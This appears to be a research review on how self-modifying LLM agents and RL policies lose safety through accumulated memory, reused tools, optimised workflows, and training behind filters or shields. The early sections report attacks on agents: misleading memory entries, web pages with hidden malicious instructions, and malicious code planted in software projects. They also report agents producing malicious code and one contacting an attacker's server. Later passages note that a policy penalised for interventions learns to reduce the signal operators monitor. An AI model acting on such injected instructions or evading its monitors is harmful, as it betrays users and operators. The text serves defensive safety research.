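Attack success rose early and stayed high as the agents gained experience, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety continued to decline. Storing refusals of harmful requests in memory limited the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Replaying refusals during fine-tuning also reduced the number of harmless tasks they completed.

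Other results are more mixed. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and accurate feedback on whether each answer was right. They then froze the memory and scored the agents on safety, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. With a memory method called ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.758 to 0.581 in tool use but barely changed in coding (0.846 to 0.844). With a different memory method, its science score rose from 0.714 to 0.782.

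Liu and colleagues also found no loss of safety in agents that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an agent edit its own instruction file. The researchers gave four models an instruction file that one agent had rewritten during this period, then exposed them to 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded less often than with the original file, falling from 53% to 33% for the most vulnerable model and by one case for two others. About a third of the network's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, which may explain the improvement. If so, the effect of memory on safety depends on what the agent reads.

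*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models whose memories mixed correct and misleading entries. By the third round of queries, attacks succeeded 80.1% of the time, or 87.8% when simulated users had rewarded risky shortcuts. Memory clearly mattered on questions that needed only an answer, where first-round attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 67% of the time with memory and 27% without. But on tasks that required tools, two Qwen models did about as badly without memory, so those tasks are poor evidence that memory caused the failures.

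### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks to test how they reused their own tools. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could store the program it wrote. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain file paths leading outside the intended folder. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of these failures, the stored tool was flawed, while in the rest the agent left out a necessary check when using a sound tool.

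A tool can also be adequate for one purpose and unsafe for another. One agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients.

Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. They report a rate of zero before the agents began storing tools, but that baseline means little because an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse an unsafe one. An agent that wrote new code each time might have made the same mistakes.

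Imported code was a greater problem. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into eight popular software projects to create 371 test cases, then asked agents to package the projects as tools. Qwen3-235B had the highest refusal rate of the six models, at only 7.28%. Adding a prompt to check a project's safety before packaging it raised that rate to 69.0%, and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. The models could therefore detect many of the threats but seldom checked for them unprompted.

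In Liu and colleagues' tests, newer models accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut the acceptance rate to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but the rate was still 87% for Kimi-K2 and 89% for Seed-OSS. The reminder was less effective at reducing unsafe reuse of the agents' own tools, which stayed at 40% for Claude and rose from 40% to 52% for Kimi-K2.

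An agent's *workflow*, the arrangement of steps and model calls used to solve a task, can change its safety too. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to find the best coding workflow for Qwen2.5-72B. The selected workflow, which generated three answers and chose one, raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. With this seemingly harmless change, refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

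In one example, the selection step chose code that really contacted an attacker's server over a harmless simulation because the real version was more detailed. Refusals may also be rare because the step discards them whenever it can. If each of the three answers has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the answers are independent, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. However, three answers from one model are unlikely to be fully independent. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

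### Checking what the agent keeps

Methods that protect parameters, such as EWC and SafeAnchor, cannot prevent this loss of safety, because the weights still encode the disposition to refuse but the context outweighs it. A developer who retests the model without its memory, tools and workflow will therefore not detect the problem.

Damage to an agent's memory is easier to undo than damage to its weights, because an operator can delete a record or restore an earlier memory. Clearing the whole memory would also remove the useful things the agent had learned. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, keeping versions that are known to be safe, and running safety tests before a change takes effect.

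A more selective approach is to test each lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, require the agent to state when a lesson applies, what it changes and how to check the result. Their system then applies the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests:

- eight tasks on which the lesson should help;
- 16 tasks designed to reveal whether the agent applies it too broadly;
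- 16 tasks that the agent can already solve.

The system stores the lesson if the lesson raises the average score on the first set by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average on the third by no more than 0.01. If a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, the system can narrow the lesson's scope and test it once more.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Across the experiments, 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% without the tests for overly broad use. Replacing the measured results with a language model's judgement lowered the agent's success rate on web tasks from 39.8% to 36.7%.

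With only 16 tests for overly broad use, a single failure exceeds the 5% limit. Even so, a lesson that causes failures in 10% of such situations has about a 19% chance of passing all 16. The tests also protect only the behavior they measure, so to preserve refusals they would have to include harmful requests that the agent currently refuses.

The score must also be independent of the feedback that produced the lesson. Suppose the service agent's proposed lesson is to offer refunds to everyone who asks about returns, and the test uses a customer who only wants to know the policy. The test would expose the problem if the score measures whether the agent answered the question, but the lesson would probably pass if the score is the customer's rating.

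A lesson that was right when the agent stored it can become wrong later. For example, an agent may keep retrieving advice about an old version of a software interface after the interface has changed (*MemGuard*, 2026). *MemGuard* proposes a system that keeps the evidence for each record and uses it to decide whether to retrieve or archive the record. *Skill-V* (2026) similarly tests stored skills against new experience and revises them.

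Xie and colleagues let the agent correct misleading entries in its own memory, with web search available for some tasks. On questions, this reduced the first-round success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67% to 19%. But most models became worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends scanning a tool's code before admitting it, declaring the permissions it needs, and restricting its access to files and networks when it runs. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool at admission and having a language model check it again at each reuse, but they did not test this combination. The second check matters because many of the failures they observed involved unsafe use of sound tools.

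Operators can also screen what the agent produces, whatever its memory contains. In Cheng and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-5.2 with an external guard had a trustworthiness score of 0.735 both before and after it accumulated memories. The score fell to 0.581 without the guard and to 0.665 with a safety prompt. However, the guard also reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of science questions from 87.5% to 75.0%.

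A simpler safeguard for the refund agent would be a payment system that rejects any refund without a matching return request. Nothing in the agent's memory could change that rule, but the rule would not stop the agent from giving a customer bad advice.

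## What does a policy learn about safety when a filter blocks its mistakes?

A policy that trains behind a safety filter can learn its task well but learn almost nothing about safety, because the filter blocks the mistakes it would have learned from. In two sets of experiments, such policies did worse without the filter than policies that had never had one. Engineers who intend to keep the filter permanently may not mind, and a theorem published in 2025 supports that position. But a system that keeps learning behind a filter can also become less cautious without anyone noticing.

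### The gradient under a mask

Huang and Ontañón (2020) show the effect in a very small example in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. A policy chooses among four actions, and its only parameters are four logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. All four logits start at 1.0, so each action has a probability of 0.25. The episode ends after one action, and the reward is always 1.

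Policy-gradient training makes a chosen action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. If the policy chooses the first action, the gradient for the four logits is

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

Now suppose a mask forbids the third action. It replaces that action's logit with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before the probabilities are calculated. The other three actions get a probability of one third each, and choosing the first action now gives the gradient

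(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

The gradient for the forbidden action is exactly zero because the probabilities now depend on the constant −10⁸ instead of the policy's own logit for that action. That logit therefore stays at 1.0 however long training continues in this state.

For example, after a single training step with a step size of 1, the logits become 1.67, 0.67, 1.0 and 0.67. If someone then removes the mask, the policy takes the forbidden action with a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for each of the two permitted actions it did not choose, because the step lowered their logits without changing that of the forbidden action.

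Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is the correct gradient for the masked policy. That policy can never take the forbidden action, so it has nothing to learn about it.

A filter that corrects actions after the policy has chosen them similarly hides the policy's mistakes from training. When a barrier filter limits the robot to 1.0 m/s, the policy earns the same reward whether it proposes 1.1 or 5 m/s, so training does not favor the smaller error. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that some algorithms can store the corrected action in place of the proposed one. The policy's unsafe proposals are then missing from the data it learns from.

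### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón also tested agents without the mask in a simple strategy game, where an agent earns points by sending a worker to harvest resources. The mask stopped the agent from giving orders to units that did not exist or were not its own. They trained agents with the mask on maps of four sizes, then ran them without it. They trained other agents with a penalty for invalid orders and no mask. The table gives averages over four random seeds and, for the agents trained with a penalty, shows the best result from four penalty sizes.

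| Map size | Return with mask | Return after removing the mask | Orders to an invalid unit per episode, after removal | Best return with a penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

Huang and Ontañón emphasise that the agents still behaved usefully without the mask, and on the three larger maps they did far better than the agents trained with a penalty. For safety, though, the number of invalid orders matters more than the return. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps most of the agent's orders were invalid. An invalid order only wastes a turn in this game, but if each one had been a drive through the stairwell door, the agent would have been unsafe whatever its return.

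In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the penalty failed on larger maps. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Because the network uses the same parameters in both places, each failed attempt to descend in the corridor also makes descending less likely at the staircase. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of descending at the staircase shrinks exponentially before the agent gets there.

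A mask avoids this problem, but it gives the network no signal that would help it tell states where an action is allowed from states where it is forbidden. In masked training, the network's internal features for the two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8. For the office robot, "forward" is a good action almost everywhere, so a network that barely distinguishes the stairwell door from other doors will probably favour "forward" there too.

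To remedy this, Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict the mask as well as to act, which reduced the correlation to about 0.4. The agent scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions and 43.9 when it used the true mask. But the predictor shares most of its network with the policy, which makes it a learned constraint. It also needs the true mask to learn from. If engineers remove the mask and the agent keeps training on its task, nothing corrects the predictor as the shared network changes.

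### Adding a safety reward

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement of how much a policy depends on its filter. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal on a flat area with obstacles and walls. Each policy trained with a barrier filter, an extra safety reward, both or neither. The table shows how often each reached the goal without a collision in 1,000 random test layouts.

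| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter was nearly perfect while the filter was on. When the researchers switched the filter off, that policy did worse than the one trained without a filter. The ordinary reward included a small penalty for collisions. The policy trained without a filter could learn from that penalty, but the filtered policy seldom or never incurred it because it stayed safe throughout training.

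The safety reward restores the missing signal by judging what the policy proposed instead of what the robot did. It has two parts:

min(dh/dt + α · h, 0) + exp(−(v_proposed − v_safe)² / σ²) − 1

The first part measures how far the proposal violates the barrier condition, and the rest measures how much the filter had to change it. For the robot 0.5 m from the wall, with α = 2 and σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1.6 m/s scores −0.6 on the first part and −0.76 on the rest, for a total of −1.36. A proposal of 1.1 m/s scores −0.14, and 1.0 m/s scores zero. The training signal is now different for slightly unsafe and very unsafe proposals.

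Most of what the policies learned about safety came from this reward. When tested without a filter, policies trained with the reward alone succeeded 91.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for those trained with both the reward and the filter. That difference could easily be due to chance in 1,000 tests. The gap was wider when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, with 87.6% success for the reward alone and 91.7% for both.

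Yang and colleagues then used both methods to train a humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter in the real world. They left the filter out because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a runtime filter difficult to use on a humanoid. The robot steered round obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high, where a policy trained without these methods stumbled. The paper gives no failure rate for these demonstrations. In the simulated navigation task, the policy trained with both methods still failed 7.3% of the time without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it.

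A policy trained this way has learned part of an architectural constraint. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the policy retains what it learned after further training on speed alone.

### Penalties for blocked moves in Snake

Penalising blocked actions does not always work so well. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. At each crossing, a probabilistic shield blocks corridors where the risk of a collision in the next several steps is too high.

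The researchers trained one group of agents without a shield and one with a shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1%. Two more groups had an "informed shield", which also subtracted 100 points for each blocked action. One of these shields used the 1% threshold and the other used 50%. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers switched the shield off and ran the current policy for 1,000 games.

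All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones, but they generally collided more often without the shield. The table shows the final results for a reckless agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

| Training | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
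| Shield with penalty, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalty, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, no agent lost through a collision, and all four won about equally often. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the agent trained with a plain shield. The penalty made up less than half of that difference. It worked better for a cautious agent that concentrated on eating apples, but only with the strict threshold. With the 50% threshold, the cautious agent also failed to learn the safety rule.

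Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early to be informative. An unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes a crash, whereas the informed shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several steps later. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. The agent lost 100 points for a blocked corridor whether the risk was 2% or 90%, and the same 100 points for losing the game. Yang and colleagues' safety reward, by contrast, grew with the size of the error. In drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also got the best results from a penalty based on the size of the correction.

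### Sudden and gradual removal

Engineers can also withdraw a shield while the agent is still learning, so that it experiences some of its own mistakes. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six grid-world tasks in which the agent could not see everything it needed to know. One task, for example, was to avoid a patrolling robot with a limited field of view. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In two of the four conditions, the researchers kept the shield fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks.

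| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

Withdrawing the shield gradually worked far better. The agent occasionally experienced the consequences of an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most of the others, so it could adjust before it had to act without the shield. There were few violations during learning partly because the shield was still blocking actions, but the five violations afterwards suggest that the agent had learned much of the rule.

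Even when the shield was removed suddenly, these agents were safer than agents that had never had one, the opposite of what happened in *Snake*. The tasks probably explain much of this. Rewards were so rare that unshielded agents often failed to learn the task. In one task, an agent moving at random reached its goal about 1% of the time. The shield kept agents alive long enough to find a good route, which is often also a safe one. Carr and colleagues' agents also kept learning after the shield was removed.

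A deployed filter will probably fail suddenly, for example because a sensor breaks or a technician disables the filter for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on. Sudden removal is therefore a better guide than gradual removal to what would happen in deployment. Even so, it may be optimistic, because these agents could learn from their accidents and a robot rewarded only for speed would not.

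### Lost caution behind a working filter

The same process could affect a policy that was safe at release. Suppose the second office robot, which learned in simulation to avoid the stairs, gets a filter as an extra precaution and then keeps learning from its deliveries. If an update makes it head for the stairwell door, the filter turns it back, so the accident record stays clean and the policy gets no penalty that would restore its caution. The experiments so far do not test this sequence directly, because their policies learned behind a filter from the start, but the mechanism does not depend on whether the policy starts out safe.

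The loss can matter before the filter fails completely. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the policy makes one unsafe proposal a day, the filter will let one through about every 1,000 days. If continued learning leads the policy to make 200 unsafe proposals a day, one will get through about every five days, even though the filter works as well as before. An engineer who tested the filter with the original policy would have greatly underestimated the risk.

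### Interventions as a warning signal

The rate at which the filter intervenes could serve as a warning. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a correction reveals an unsafe proposal before any violation occurs, and that its size indicates how unsafe the proposal was. They penalize corrections during training, but an operator could also record them and investigate when they become larger or more frequent.

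The overall intervention rate may barely change when a robot stops respecting a constraint that rarely applies. Suppose the filter normally intervenes in 2% of the robot's steps, mostly in crowded corridors, and the robot spends one step in 1,000 beside the stairs. If it loses all its caution there, the rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Operators would need a separate rate for each kind of hazard, measured only over the steps when the robot is near it. Even then, a robot that has made no deliveries near the stairs for months will produce no data about them.

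An action mask produces no interventions to count, because the policy chooses only from the permitted actions. The operator would have to record the probability the policy gave to forbidden actions before the mask removed them. The operator would then see a rise from 0.60 to 0.99 for "forward" at the stairwell door, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

The intervention rate leaves out every unsafe action that the filter wrongly allows. A falling rate could therefore mean that the policy has become safer or that it has moved into situations the filter handles badly. If training penalises interventions, the policy learns to reduce the number the operator is watching, which makes a low rate harder to interpret. A high rate may be harmless. For example, a policy that always proposes full speed and lets the filter slow it down will trigger constant corrections while the robot drives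 safely.

None of these studies tested how well the intervention rate predicts a policy's behaviour without its filter. A more direct check is to regularly run a copy of the current policy with the shield off, as Könighofer and colleagues did. For a physical robot, this requires a good simulator or a test area where mistakes do no damage.

### If the filter is permanent

The objection to this is that a policy need not be safe on its own if it will never run without the filter. Engineers do not redesign a car's engine just because it can push the car past the speed limit. On this view, what matters is how the policy and filter behave together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument a mathematical basis.

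They consider a task in which the probability of ever reaching a failure state must be exactly zero. The *maximal safe set* plays the role of a shield's winning region, and an action is safe if it can lead only to states in this set. A *perfect filter* φ takes a state s and a proposed action a, and has two properties:

- its output φ(s, a) is always a safe action;
- if the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

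Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy may propose anything, but the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a). Their theorem makes three claims about this filtered problem:

1. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces.
2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
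3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered problem, then the same policy running through the same filter comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy could achieve in the original problem.

The third claim rests on a short argument. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state. Because the filter can output every safe action and no others,

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)].

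The left side describes the best choice in the filtered problem, and the right side describes the best safe choice in the original one. Since the two sides are equal in every state, the problems have the same optimal values.

For example, suppose the highest safe speed at some point is 1.0 m/s and faster is better. The best safe policy drives at 1.0. In the filtered problem, proposals of 1.0, 1.6 and 5 m/s are all optimal if the filter turns each into 1.0. The theorem guarantees that the robot will perform as well as possible whichever of these the policy learns. It doesn't imply that the policy will learn 1.0, so it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result that a filter-trained policy fails when the filter is off.

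The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the environment and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect, unchanging filter exists. The usual conditions for convergence, such as enough exploration, also apply. A system that keeps learning usually does so because something has changed, which conflicts with the assumption of a fixed environment and fixed rewards. If only the rewards change, the policy has to learn a new optimum but stays safe meanwhile, because the safety claim depends only on the starting state and the filter. A change in how the robot or its surroundings behave is more serious, because a filter that was perfect for the old conditions may not be safe in the new ones.

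Perfect filters are also hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods do not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the simulated car in their experiments had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. They tested two approximate filters based on a learned backup policy. One worked much like a predictive safety filter. It allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the backup policy could then stop the car. This filter had no violations in either task across five random seeds. The other used a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, but fewer than standard training or constrained policy optimization. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained with the other methods.

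### Policies that adapt to their filter

If the filter is going to stay, there is a good case for training the policy with it. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call the resulting back-and-forth *chattering*. In their tests on a small drone, a controller trained without the filter followed its course poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

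Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to games between two robots and test the idea on four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach its opponent's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then used this filter both when training the playing policies and in the matches. The policies received no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it, but they learned from its effects to choose tactics that avoided unnecessary corrections.

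For comparison, the researchers trained policies with four other safety methods and tested each with and without the same filter. They also ran a version of the game in which one robot attacked and the other defended.

| Training method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: matches without a violation | Attack and defence: wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
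| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% |
| Reward penalty, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every method safer in the symmetric game but barely improved win rates. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rates of all three methods in the table, by as much as 22 percentage points. Only constrained policy optimization won more often with the filter, rising from 22.3% to 30.6%. An operator who adds a filter to an existing policy should therefore expect to retrain the policy.

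The filter in this study was far from perfect. Even the policies trained with it committed a violation in about one symmetric match in ten. In real matches against a person, the robot avoided violations in eight of ten as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Because the filter can fail, it would help if the policy were also cautious, but Wu and colleagues did not test their policies with the filter off.

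Training with both a filter and a safety reward may give the benefits of each. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, adding the reward did not reduce success with the filter on, and it raised success with the filter off from 38.7% to 92.7%. Operators who keep training the policy after deployment would have to keep the safety reward, or the policy could gradually come to depend on the filter again. They would also have to repeat some of the training whenever engineers revised the filter, because a policy that has adapted to one set of corrections may perform poorly under another.

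## When do architectural constraints stop working?

A shield or filter can stop protecting people even if it doesn't change, because its guarantee depends on conditions that may hold at release but fail later. These conditions concern the model, the rule, the sensors, the available actions and the learner's access to the mechanism.

Architectural constraints sometimes stop working because of ordinary wear. If the office robot's distance sensor drifts by a millimetre a week, it will read about 0.1 m too far after two years, and the filter will let the robot drive into the wall. Worn brakes can also cause a collision. At 0.8 m from a wall, the barrier filter described earlier allows 1.6 m/s, and brakes that slow the robot at 2 m/s² stop it within 0.64 m. Once the brakes have worn to 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.28 m, so no command can prevent the collision. Regular inspection can catch both faults,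 but a change in the robot's surroundings is harder to catch because nothing in the robot is broken.

### A robot that starts to slide

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to a shield when the floor becomes slippery. A simulated robot had to cross a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, 16 of them holes, from one corner to the opposite one. The shield used a small neural network to predict how far each action would move the robot, and it blocked any move predicted to end in a hole. For the first 350 episodes, each move covered one tile. For the next 200, the robot slid one tile further in the same direction, and for the last 150, it moved one tile again. The researchers ran this sequence 50 times.

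During the first 350 episodes, the shielded robot never fell into a hole, whereas a robot without a shield kept falling for about 150 episodes. In the episodes just after the floor changed, the shielded robot fell too. If a hole lies two tiles ahead, for example, the shield's model predicts that the robot will stop on the safe tile in between, so the shield allows the move and the robot slides into the hole. A robot whose policy had stopped learning would have fallen in the same way, because the fault lay in the shield's model of the floor.

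When a prediction is wrong, this shield collects 1,000 new samples and retrains its network, so it recovers after a while. Over the whole test, the shield cut the average rate at which the robot reached unsafe states from 0.77% to 0.0156%. But the lower figure includes hundreds of episodes in which the shield's model was accurate, so it understates the danger just after the change.

The researchers' remedy, the "fear field", widens the forbidden area around each hole by the size of the latest prediction error. If the robot slides one tile further than predicted, every tile within one tile of a hole becomes forbidden. In the example, the shield still wrongly predicts that the robot will stop on the tile before the hole, but it blocks the move because that tile is now forbidden. The extra margin disappears after the model correctly predicts 800 steps in a row.

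This reduced the rate of unsafe states to 0.00179%, and in 60% of the runs the robot never reached one. But the margin appears only after a first wrong prediction, which is harmless unless it happens near a hole. The robot also took longer to find a new route, since a one-tile margin around 16 holes can rule out up to 80 of the 100 tiles. In two of the 50 runs, the robot never recovered after the floor returned to normal. The shield's model stayed wrong, and the robot kept entering unsafe states and never collected the data that would have corrected the model.

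### Planning for the worst plausible floor

Another approach is to build a shield that is safe under a range of conditions. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded outcomes of each action to calculate an interval that probably contains the true probability of each outcome. The shield then assumes the worst values in those intervals.

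Suppose the office robot has crossed a patch of floor n times without slipping. With the type of interval they use, at 95% confidence, the highest slip probability consistent with this record is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The upper bound on the risk is 31% after 10 safe crossings, 3.6% after 100 and 0.37% after 1,000. If the shield's limit is 5%, it blocks the patch after 10 crossings and allows it after 100. The plain average would give a risk of zero after the first safe crossing.

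Their shield also keeps a running budget for risk. Earlier probabilistic shields let an agent keep repeating a permitted shortcut, but this one does not. Suppose the limit is 10% and a shortcut has an 8% crash risk. If y is the budget that remains after the agent takes the shortcut safely, then 0.08 + 0.92y can be at most 0.10, so y is at most 2.2% and the shield blocks a second 8% shortcut. The researchers prove that every policy that obeys the shield keeps its total risk within the limit, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals.

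They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including two versions of the game *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level except with the smallest samples in the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, which left too much uncertainty for any robust shield to meet it. Their reward was low with few samples but rose with more data to nearly that of a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from plain averages often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

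The proof assumes the environment is unknown but fixed. If the environment changes, old data can hide the change. Suppose the robot has crossed the patch 1,000 times without slipping, and then a cleaner waxes the floor, which raises the true risk of slipping to 20%. After another 100 crossings with 20 slips, the combined record shows 20 slips in 1,100 crossings. The upper end of the interval is only about 2.8%, so a shield with a 5% limit still allows the patch. The shield would need to detect the change and discard the old records, which would widen its intervals again.

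### Inferring what has changed

A robot may be able to adapt faster if its designers know in advance which properties are likely to vary. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield for robots whose mass, friction and similar properties change without a direct signal. They first train a set of networks g₁, …, g_k on movements recorded under many conditions. During use, the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

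ŝ = Σ bᵢ · gᵢ(s, a),

and fits the weights bᵢ to the robot's recent movements. A heavier load or a smoother floor changes these weights within an episode, and neither the policy nor the networks need retraining.

The shield also subtracts a margin for uncertainty in its predictions. In a task where the robot must keep its distance from obstacles, an action's safety score is the predicted distance beyond the required minimum, minus twice the error bound Γ. The shield adjusts Γ so that about 98% of recent prediction errors fall below it. If an action is predicted to leave 0.30 m beyond the minimum and Γ is 0.10 m, the score is 0.10 and the action passes. If the predictions get worse and Γ rises to 0.20 m, the score falls to −0.10 and the shield rejects the action.

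The researchers tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, drawing new physical properties for every episode. They combined the shield with RCPO, a Lagrangian method, and also penalized risky actions during training. At each check, the shield chose among candidate actions sampled from the policy. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of steps that violated the safety rule.

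| Task | RCPO alone | With shield and penalty, 10 candidates | With shield and penalty, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot: goal | 16.35 (2.50%) | 16.40 (2.29%) | 14.37 (2.34%) |
| Point robot: button | 8.97 (1.69%) | 8.22 (1.98%) | 7.34 (1.58%) |
| Point robot: push | 0.12 (0.63%) | 0.36 (0.65%) | 0.31 (0.53%) |
| Point robot: circle | 30.78 (2.47%) | 29.97 (2.16%) | 28.24 (1.87%) |
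| Car: goal | 15.64 (2.23%) | 13.65 (1.84%) | 13.23 (2.65%) |
| Car: button | 5.74 (1.89%) | 5.52 (1.92%) | 4.88 (1.52%) |
| Car: push | −0.09 (0.60%) | 0.23 (0.86%) | 0.00 (0.50%) |
| Car: circle | 11.83 (1.58%) | 11.61 (1.44%) | 11.08 (1.49%) |

The improvement is small. Averaged over the eight tasks, violations fell from 1.70% to 1.64% with 10 candidates and to 1.56% with 50, and with 10 candidates they rose in half the tasks. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each method was run with only three random seeds. The gain was larger with another base algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian. On the point robot's circle task, violations fell from 13.4% to 2.4% with 10 candidates, but the training penalty alone reduced them to 2.2%, so little of that drop can be attributed to the shield. Kwon and colleagues also tested physical properties more extreme than those used in training, and report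 that the shield and penalty together usually balanced return and safety better than the other methods.

This shield gives a weaker guarantee than the shields in the second section because it executes the best-scoring candidate action even when none passes. Its long-run violation rate is proven to be at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is how often the prediction error exceeds its bound and ε is how often no candidate passes. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. The shield also applies no uncertainty margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, just after the physical properties have changed, because it is still collecting the errors it needs to set Γ.

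### Rebuilding the shield from experience

A shield can also learn its model while the agent works. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) specify which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The shield counts how often each outcome occurs, and every 1,000 episodes it recalculates its probability intervals and the list of permitted actions.

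In one of the five tasks, an agent collects points near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, the trained agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, only 3.9% were unsafe, but the reward fell to 8.27. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, 4.5% were unsafe and the reward was 19.86. The learned shield led to a lower reward because its probability estimates were uncertain. In another task, where the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, the learned shield reduced unsafe episodes from 40.1% to zero and the reward from 9.57 to 5.12.

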